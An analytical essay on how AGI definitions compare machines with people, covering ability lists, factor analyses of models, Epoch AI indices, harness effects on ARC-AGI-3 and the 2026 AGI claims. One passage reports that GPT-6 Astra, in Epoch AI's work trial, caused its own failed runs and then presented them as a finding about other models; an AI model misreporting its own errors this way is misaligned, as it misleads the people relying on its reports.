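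Risk can also arise without the combination. Aguirre grants that a person could use a capable tool to design chemical weapons, and he compares tools to chainsaws, which are dangerous without having any aims. His distinction is still worth keeping, because a chainsaw's owner can put it down, and the main question about a highly autonomous system is whether its owner could stop it.

### Creativity

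Lists disagree about creativity because its score depends partly on someone else, which is also true of collaboration. A common definition requires a creative work to be both new and good, and Burnell and colleagues leave creativity off their list partly because people disagree about what is good. They add that intelligent behavior in general may consist of producing new and good results, in which case a separate entry for creativity would measure nothing extra.

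Hendrycks and colleagues' retrieval domain includes producing many ideas quickly, such as different ways to call someone irrational. This is narrower than creativity, because a system could do well with a long list of dull answers. Morris and colleagues want a test of AGI to include creativity, and they criticize OpenAI's charter for its focus on economic value, which may not capture the intelligence it takes to make art.

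Disagreement between judges makes creativity harder to measure, but it can still be done. A panel could compare stories or designs by people and by AI without knowing which were which, as experts did with office work in OpenAI's GDPval test. If the panel preferred the AI's work as often as the work of a typical person in the comparison group, the system would have met a human standard, even if the judges didn't agree on what creativity is.

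### What a system tends to do

Burnell and colleagues separate propensities, such as how far a system's behavior agrees with human values, from their ten faculties because propensities describe what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Similarly, an intelligent person who embezzles money is still intelligent, though an employer would want to know about the embezzlement.

Researchers can also measure propensities numerically. Lassiter and Bent describe a method by Rabanser and colleagues in which risk is the share of tasks where an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and commits four minor violations and one serious one, each on a different task. The average severity is 0.4, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. An agent that breaks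 a rule on only two of the 100 tasks, with one serious violation each time, has the same risk. An agent that refuses every task has a risk of zero, so the number is informative only alongside a measure of how much the agent gets done.

Testers often find it hard to tell a propensity from an ability because they only see what the system does. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as an ability that AGI needs. If a system never asks, it may be unable to recognize that it is stuck, or its training may have rewarded it for always giving an answer. Testers can check by telling the system that asking is allowed and carries no penalty. If it then asks at the right moments, it already had the ability.

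## Does a list taken from human psychology fit machines?

Psychologists built CHC theory by studying how people differ from one another. AI systems differ from people and from each other in other ways, so categories that describe people well may not fit machines. This is a bigger problem for the ten-domain definition, which follows CHC closely, than for Google DeepMind's list, which draws on experiments and patient studies.

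### Learning a colleague's name

Factor analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it. Suppose 1,000 healthy adults each spend a morning with a new colleague, and when a psychologist asks for the colleague's name the next day, 990 of them know it. Half of the 1,000 also pass a reasoning test. Even if all ten people who forgot the name fail the reasoning test, the two results correlate at only 0.10. The psychologist would probably drop the name question as uninformative, although someone who could never learn a name would struggle in almost any job.

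Psychologists usually solve this problem by making the test harder. If they teach everyone 40 names at once, the scores spread out and a learning factor can appear. But this factor describes how much people store when everyone can store something. It is of little use for distinguishing between storing a few names and storing none, which is the important distinction for a language model that keeps nothing between sessions.

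CHC theory includes learning, so a list based on it will reveal this weakness in a machine. But the list could miss an ability that people share so evenly that nobody has thought to write a harder test for it. Even when an ability is on the list, its importance among people is a poor guide to how much lacking it entirely would limit a machine.

Learning from practice may be a similar case. Almost any adult gets better at a board game after playing it several times. In *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, described a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex game called Earthborne Rangers. The institute found little evidence that the models learned from experience.

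The example of the colleague's name also shows that a machine can have one ability without another that goes with it in people. Someone who uses the name correctly all morning will usually still know it the next day, so a tester could treat the morning's performance as a rough sign of longer-term memory. A language model can use the name correctly while the conversation fits in its context window, yet not know it in the next conversation.

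A machine can also score well on knowledge and badly on reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses Raymond Cattell's "investment hypothesis" that people's fluid reasoning helps them learn and so builds up their knowledge. If that is right, a person with a large vocabulary has probably been reasoning well for years. A language model gets its vocabulary from training on text, so a high vocabulary score is weaker evidence that it can reason. Under the ten-domain definition, for example, GPT-4 got eight out of ten for general knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

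A human list can also include abilities that machines don't need. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems. They also expect machines to have cognitive processes that people lack, and note that some machines can already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### What factor analyses of AI systems have found

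Researchers can avoid relying on human data by running the same kind of analysis on AI systems, with each model in place of a person. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) did this with the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Ryan Burnell later led the Google DeepMind paper, and his co-author Andrew Conway also co-wrote process overlap theory.

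The models showed a positive manifold like the one in people, with an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores:

- comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage or summarizing a news article (33%)
- language modeling, which is predicting the next piece of a text (31%)
- reasoning, such as solving math problems and finding patterns (17%)

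These factors only partly match human categories. Burnell had labeled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. The two tasks labeled deduction did not load mainly on the reasoning factor, while TruthfulQA, labeled a test of knowledge, did. Burnell suggests that a model has to reason to avoid the false answers that TruthfulQA's questions invite. Language modeling has no obvious counterpart on the CHC list, because tests of human ability don't measure how well people predict the next word of a web page.

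The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard measure of fit where 1 is perfect. The authors expected this with so few AI models, and a second method better suited to small samples produced three similar factors.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), with scores for 591 language models on 12 tests. They matched the tests to four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The four abilities did not appear as separate factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the statistical model that fitted their data had one factor that loaded heavily on every test and another that mixed knowledge with reading and writing. Its fit on the same measure was 0.984.

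That counts against the idea that CHC theory describes the structure of language models. The ten-domain definition treats these four abilities as separate domains, but in this sample they were mostly one ability. The tests may partly explain this. If the reading and knowledge tests both use multiple-choice questions in English, a model that handles that format well will do well on both.

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues found a different structure in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025). They analyzed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks and found a chain of three abilities. General problem solving influenced instruction following, which in turn influenced mathematical reasoning. Nobody has proposed this chain as a description of people, but an analysis of only six benchmarks could not have recovered anything like the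 CHC list, even if it fit the models.

All three studies used models that are now old. Even the newest model in the 2023 study dated from early that year. The results are therefore mainly useful for showing what this method can and can't establish.

### Does the general factor reflect intelligence or size?

If a teacher gives a vocabulary test and a long-jump test to children aged 5 to 15, the scores will correlate strongly because older children know more words and jump farther. This correlation does not show that vocabulary and jumping depend on a common ability.

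Language models also differ greatly in size. The largest model in the 2023 study had 530 billion parameters, or weights, about 1,300 times as many as the smallest. The correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.70 for the comprehension factor, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modeling. If size were the only thing two factors had in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with size. The table compares this prediction with the actual correlations.

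| Pair of factors | Predicted from size alone | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Comprehension and language modeling | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Reasoning and language modeling | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The predictions are fairly close, and all three are well within the margin of error for 29 models. These data therefore give no good reason to believe in a general ability beyond whatever comes with larger model size.

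In the larger study, by Ilić and Gignac, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor, and extra parameters helped less and less as models grew. The rest of the variation could still come from something other than a shared mental process. Parameter count is only part of training compute, since developers can train a small model for much longer. Models also share training data. If one company's training text happens to include the questions from several tests, its models will do better on all of them, which looks like a general ability.

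Many of the models are also closely related. In the 2023 study, 17 of the 29 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Many models on public leaderboards are adjusted versions of the same few base models. Testing 591 people from a handful of families would provide less evidence than testing 591 unrelated people. Jin and colleagues dealt with this by controlling for the base model, a major strength of their study.

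A defender of the general factor can reply that size and intelligence are compatible explanations. A larger model may score higher because it is better at thinking, just as older children know more words. I think this is right, but it makes the factor a summary of how well developed a model is.

A 2023 study found that instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions and answering questions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modeling (−0.50). A single stage of training can apparently improve one ability while harming another, so a developer can produce models with combinations of strengths and weaknesses that are rare or unknown in people.

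Factor analysis of machines, like factor analysis of people, misses any ability that doesn't vary among those tested. None of those 29 models could store lasting memories, so even a perfect memory test would have given them all zero and produced no memory factor. A list built only from differences between AI systems would leave out whatever they all lack, which is what a definition of human-level AI most needs to include.

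### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

Zhou and colleagues avoided this blind spot in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated how much of each ability a question requires, and these ratings don't depend on whether people differ in that ability.

Each of the 18 scales starts at 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability at all. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, comprehension, logical reasoning, metacognition and understanding other minds. Five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual and how long a task is. A question about whether two medicines are safe together might get a 4 for knowledge of applied science, a 2 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

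A language model rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, covering 63 tasks, on the scales. The researchers compared these ratings with the answers of 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Each score in the resulting profile can be interpreted on its own, whereas a factor score only compares a model with the others in the sample.

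The researchers also trained a statistical predictor to use a question's ratings to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. It was right about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It beat predictors that used the question text directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks not in its training data.

The best evidence that a list of human-like abilities can usefully describe machines is that ratings based on such a list predict language models' results on unfamiliar tests. The rating scales resemble the 14 abilities that Tolan and colleagues linked to jobs. If these categories had nothing to do with how the models succeed and fail, the ratings shouldn't predict those results.

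The 88% is hard to judge without a baseline. If a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. The ratings may also partly reflect what is difficult for language models, since a language model produced them. People still had to choose the 18 scales, and none of them covers keeping memories between sessions or controlling a body, so a profile could look complete while leaving both out.

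### Epoch AI's separate scores for mathematics and software

Epoch AI has more recent data on whether models have distinct strengths. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an *α* of 0.1, a model with a capability of 166 should score about 83% and one at 170 about 88%.

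To get a mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark but recalculates the model's capability from mathematics benchmarks alone. It does the same for software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 170.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest, although their shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing.

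So the domains are partly separate in recent models, but the differences are small. Astra's two domain scores are six points apart, while GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some gaps are also no larger than Epoch AI's revisions to its scores. By late October 2026, Fable 5.1's general score was 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), two points higher than in Lee's comparison. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can change the scores of older models.

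In these indices, difficulty means difficulty for other AI systems, so they don't measure how close a model is to human level. Astra could score higher in mathematics than in software and still be further from human experts in mathematics. The indices also can't be used to tell whether AI has improved faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same overall rate as the general index.

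### Do domain scores predict useful work?

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work. Even so, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

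The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Astra set the answer-length limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, while a human designer produced a simple one.

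An employer could not have foreseen the first mistake from Astra's record mathematics score. Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to benchmark design. Designers usually choose tasks that are easy to grade, and set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by human performance. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. A high score on such tests mostly shows skill at the well-defined part of a job, which models already do best.

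The gap remained the following month, despite higher scores. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the general index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two named models and four others on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

These trials don't show that benchmark scores are useless. A pass mark this high hides progress, because work that needs one small correction fails along with worthless work. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. The trials also covered only six models and 11 tasks from one research institute, which is too few to measure how closely domain scores match work results.

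The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, covers a wider range of work. Human evaluators compare AI's results on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, with those of a paid professional. When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. A reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article pointed out that GPT-5 managed only 1.7%, although it scored 57% under the ten-domain definition.

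The rise to 15.8% suggests that models with better benchmark scores do more useful work, though some of the improvement came from better harnesses. The comparison for GPT-5 shows that the two percentages mean very different things. A project succeeds only if every important part is good enough, while a total score gives credit for each part separately. For example, an agent that is 90% reliable at each of 20 necessary steps will finish all of them only about 12% of the time.

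A little evidence suggests that strengths in particular domains carry over to work. The consultancy SemiAnalysis made a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall but bad at software engineering. Its predecessor had the same relative weakness on Epoch AI's software index. We would expect this if domain scores carry over, but it is one case, and the two results come from different versions of the model.

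The comparison is also between software tests and software work, and software engineering is not an ability like memory. None of these studies measured a model's full profile of abilities and then checked whether it predicted job performance.

### How defenders of human lists reply

The strongest reply is that a definition of human-level AI doesn't have to describe how machines work internally. If an educated adult can remember a colleague's name and a system can't, the system does not match the adult, whatever the factor analyses show. Psychology only has to supply a good list of what people can do. Hendrycks and colleagues partly take this position by weighting their domains equally instead of relying on human correlations.

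This reply justifies the choice of domains, but not shortcuts that depend on correlations between people's test scores. A psychologist can estimate someone's general ability from a few tests because the results predict how that person would do on many others. With a machine, testers have to check each ability directly, and they should include easy tasks that almost every adult can do, as Burnell and colleagues recommend. The reply also doesn't justify using a total score to predict how much useful work a machine can do.

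Burnell and colleagues don't make that claim for their faculties. They say the links between the faculties and real-world performance still need evidence. But they think a system that lags behind people in any faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence, and they see the ability tests as a way to explain failures and decide what to improve.

Researchers could test that use with a trial like Epoch AI's. They would measure each system's profile, write down which tasks they expect it to fail and why, and then give it the tasks. Astra's mistake with the pilot experiment looks like a failure of metacognition, because it didn't recognize its own error. If, among systems with equally high mathematics scores, those with low metacognition scores made such mistakes much more often than the others, the human category would have helped to predict how a machine behaves.

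## How do domain scores become a verdict, and does any current system pass?

"As good as the median person" means different things in different definitions of AGI because they compare machines with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues want a sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, regardless of their skills. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

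Suppose one adult in twenty can program. Morris and colleagues would place a system that programs as well as the median programmer at the 50th percentile. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, the same system would beat the 95% who can't program and half of those who can, or 97.5% of people. For recognizing faces, which nearly every adult can do, the two standards would give almost the same result.

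Morris and colleagues turn their percentiles into five levels of performance above "No AI". A narrow system has to reach a level on only one clearly defined kind of task, while a general system has to reach it on most non-physical tasks. Their examples date from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
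| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Well-known definitions of AGI fall at very different points on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues put that claim at level 1 and OpenAI's charter at level 4. They think level 2 fits most of the other definitions they reviewed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses level 2, describing AGI as roughly median human ability on most cognitive tasks.

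The strictest standard is the best human. Testers can apply it to chess, where the best players are known, but a sample of volunteers is unlikely to include the person who is best at remembering faces. The best of 10,000 people will usually beat the best of 100, so the standard rises with the size of the sample, whereas the 99th percentile is more stable. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the sample's highest score in every faculty, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

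### Few people are above average at everything

A system that beats the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties does what most people can't. If people's scores in the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about 9% of people would be above the median in all ten. We can simulate one person's scores by drawing eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve and subtracting the eleventh from each of the other ten. A positive result is a score above the median, and all ten are positive only if the eleventh number is the smallest, which happens one time in eleven. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten.

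Burnell and colleagues describe a system above all ten medians as matching at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but under the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outperform only 9% of people in all ten. Another 9% would outperform it in all ten, and the remaining 82% would do better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

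Requiring a median score in every domain is too strict if the aim is to recognize the general intelligence ordinary people have. Someone with a slightly below-average memory can still remember names, places and plans. A lower threshold, such as the 10th percentile in every domain, would exclude fewer people and still fail a system that remembers nothing. The median makes more sense if the aim is to test whether a system could stand in for a typical person at whatever work comes up.

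### Adding scores or requiring every domain

The ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues adds up points across domains, but only a total of 100 counts as AGI. A system therefore needs full marks in every domain to qualify, even though strengths can offset weaknesses in the total score.

Morris and colleagues require a system to perform only "most" tasks. They decline to set a percentage, but expect it to be very high and probably below 100, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as learning a new skill. That question matters more than the percentage, because with a pass mark of 90% and no compulsory tasks, a system with no lasting memory could pass the ten-domain test, where memory storage counts for exactly 10% of the score.

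Morris and colleagues accept that no test can cover everything a general intelligence can do, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. Showing that a system isn't an AGI is easier than showing that it is, because a tester needs only to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. A pass is provisional, but they would accept it once the remaining failures were too unusual to matter in practice.

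*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a more exact rule, which it uses as part of a test for superintelligence. It groups tasks into families and calculates a margin for each one:

margin = (system's average − experts' average) / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is how much the gap between the system and the experts varies from task to task. The system wins a family if its margin is at least a fixed number, such as 2. Its "coverage" is the share of families it wins.

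This rule guards against lucky wins, but a system can still win with a small lead if there are enough tasks. Suppose a system leads the experts by one point and *s* is 20. With 100 tasks, the margin is 0.5 and the system doesn't win the family, but with 2,500 tasks, the margin is 2.5 and it does. Anyone giving a verdict about human level should also state how large a difference must be to matter.

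### Recalculating GPT-5's 57%

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on how Hendrycks and colleagues divided abilities into domains. They gave all ten domains equal weight, so an ability counts for more if it is split across several. Memory, for example, takes up three. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics are also separate domains, although in one large sample of language models they behaved mostly like a single ability.

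Suppose we merge knowledge, literacy and mathematics into one domain and keep the other seven. GPT-5 scored 9, 10 and 10 in those three, an average of 9.67. Its other seven scores add up to 28, so its new total would be 37.67 out of 80, or 47%.

If we merge the three memory domains instead, GPT-5's scores of 4, 0 and 4 average to a single score of 2.67. The other seven scores add up to 49, so the total is 51.67 out of 80, or 65%. The table also shows the results for GPT-4 and under stricter rules.

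| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Average, with knowledge, literacy and mathematics merged | 19% | 47% |
| Average, with the three memory domains merged | 29% | 65% |
| Average, with both merged | 18% | 54% |
| Lowest score or geometric mean of the ten domains | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score, with the memory domains merged | 0% | 27% |
| Geometric mean, with the memory domains merged | 0% | 58% |

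The stricter rules are even more sensitive than the average to the list of domains. Merging memory storage, where GPT-5 scores zero, with two other domains raises the model's geometric mean from 0% to 58%, although it still can't store a new memory.

A single number therefore can't measure how far a system is from AGI. GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in another, so by changing the weights we could give it any total from 0% to 100%. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the related argument that AI's abilities will arrive at different times, so there is "no clear finish line" for AGI.

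GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead overall. When each of two systems leads in some domains, which one has the higher overall score can depend on the weights. GPT-5 also fell short of full marks in eight of the ten domains, so it fails any rule that requires full marks in all of them, regardless of the weights.

### Testing the model or the whole system

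In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. Both scores are for games kept out of public view, and come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark.

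ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

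| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but even the worst is 96.7%. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

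OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already explained why the harness matters so much, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text.

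Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, as we would expect if it kept having to rediscover what it had already worked out. With the adapter, more reasoning made little difference.

In the summer, The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI that a standard setup without company-specific features keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use one setup for ranking models. Constantin noted that many outlets, including her own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in one generation.

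The adapter is the better choice for comparing a machine with people, because people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. Those who tested the games for ARC Prize didn't have to rely on notes. Burnell and colleagues also favor testing the whole system. They argue that companies often don't disclose how a system's parts work and that the parts may not be separable. They add that the human brain has modules too.

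The system still has to use the same harness in every domain, or the scores would belong to several systems instead of one. The harness also should not give the machine help that the people it is compared with didn't have. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results separately because its human testers had no such tools.

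A good harness can also make one model look as strong as another. Strands Agents, an open-source project for building AI agents, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The two scores are comparable only if both runs used the same games, but the choice of games alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, though only with a provider adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The new version of the model scored less than eight points higher than the previous one on the standard harness, while changing the harness still added about 30 points.

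A score of 100% on this test is higher than an ordinary person would typically get. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This baseline is stricter than a typical tester's performance because it leaves out people who gave up on the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If the hidden games are about as hard, even Astra's 62.7% was better than average. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the baseline, on average.

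### Ceiling and reliability

A benchmark score usually measures how often a system is right on one try, but people who rely on the system also need to know whether it will be right every time. Suppose a model answers 97 out of 100 easy questions correctly, and an examiner then asks each question five times and counts only those it gets right every time. The model still scores 97 if it always fails the same three questions, but it scores about 86 if it has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, because 0.97⁵ is about 0.86.

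*Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 easy questions that Kelly announced in November 2026, shows that many of the best models' errors are slips. The top five models' scores fell by roughly 11 points when they had to answer repeats and variants of the questions correctly too, so they must have got many questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because its writers started from questions that some model had already got wrong. To show that models are less reliable than people, people would also have to answer the same repeats and variants.

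Whether a system's best performance or its reliability matters more depends on the task. A mathematician can ask a model for a hundred attempts at a proof and keep one that a computer verifies, so one success is enough, but a nurse calculating a dose has to be right every time.

Morris and colleagues faced this problem when they rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. They placed it at the Expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but no higher because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that most users might get only Competent results because good prompts were hard to write. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which users reported failures from a model that had just got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

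### The claims of September 2026

After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society, which publishes research on the subject, pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed.

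These tests vary widely. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to converse like a person. The Lovelace Test requires it to create something its designers can't explain. Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot, and Nilsson's employment test covers paid jobs. The Society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

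It also included ten varied tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus had cited these tasks in his reply to Huang. An earlier list by Marcus had five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues thought that failing some of those five might rule out AGI, but that passing them might not be enough to establish it.

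The same objection applies to the ten tasks. The eight-out-of-ten rule is clear and easy to apply, unlike Brockman's and Huang's statements, but a system could pass while failing two tasks completely, and it matters which two. A model that failed two tasks for unrelated reasons would be different from one that failed both because it couldn't follow anything on video.

The Society warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into formal language and verified it. The Society was less strict in its own table, where it used evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. This is safer than using evidence from a stronger model, because later models usually keep their predecessors'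 abilities, but it isn't a test of Astra.

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that it was. The benchmark's games are small and self-contained, with fixed goals, while real problems are often open-ended. The Next Web quoted Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

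Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the model was impressive and was pleased that it tracked the games with explicit symbols and rules, an approach he had promoted for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Marcus is a longstanding critic of language models, but his prediction fits Epoch AI's later trials, in which no model met the standard for a human employee.

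Brockman's statement is harder to defend because the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter is at level 4. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests whether a system meets part of that definition, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company gave no GDPval result for Astra. Astra's published scores were uneven, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Astra passes the loosest definitions, which require only breadth. It may also be at level 2, since it is probably better than the median skilled adult at many cognitive tasks. Showing this would require the broad human comparison that Morris and colleagues describe. The evidence doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's charter definition or the ten-domain definition.

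### What has changed since GPT-5

GPT-5 is the latest model with a published total under the ten-domain definition, so we have to judge newer models by other tests. These tests suggest large gains in some of the areas where GPT-5 lost points, but provide little evidence about the rest of those areas.

**Reasoning.** GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which includes working out unstated rules from feedback, a skill ARC-AGI-3 also requires. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% earlier in 2026, so the rise to 70.3% on the standard harness took well under a year. In one maze game, played in the PRO-LONG harness, Astra began with a navigation program and extended it as it met guards and then moving patrols. This is good evidence that current models can infer rules and add to them. It is weaker evidence for the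 other half of adaptation, abandoning a rule that has stopped working, because the games' mechanics are deterministic.

GPT-5 also lost half the points for induction, on puzzles presented as pictures. ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark, uses visual puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden rule. Faisal reports that the winning score in its annual competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winners built systems specially for the competition, so their scores show what AI can do with such puzzles but not what one general system can do.

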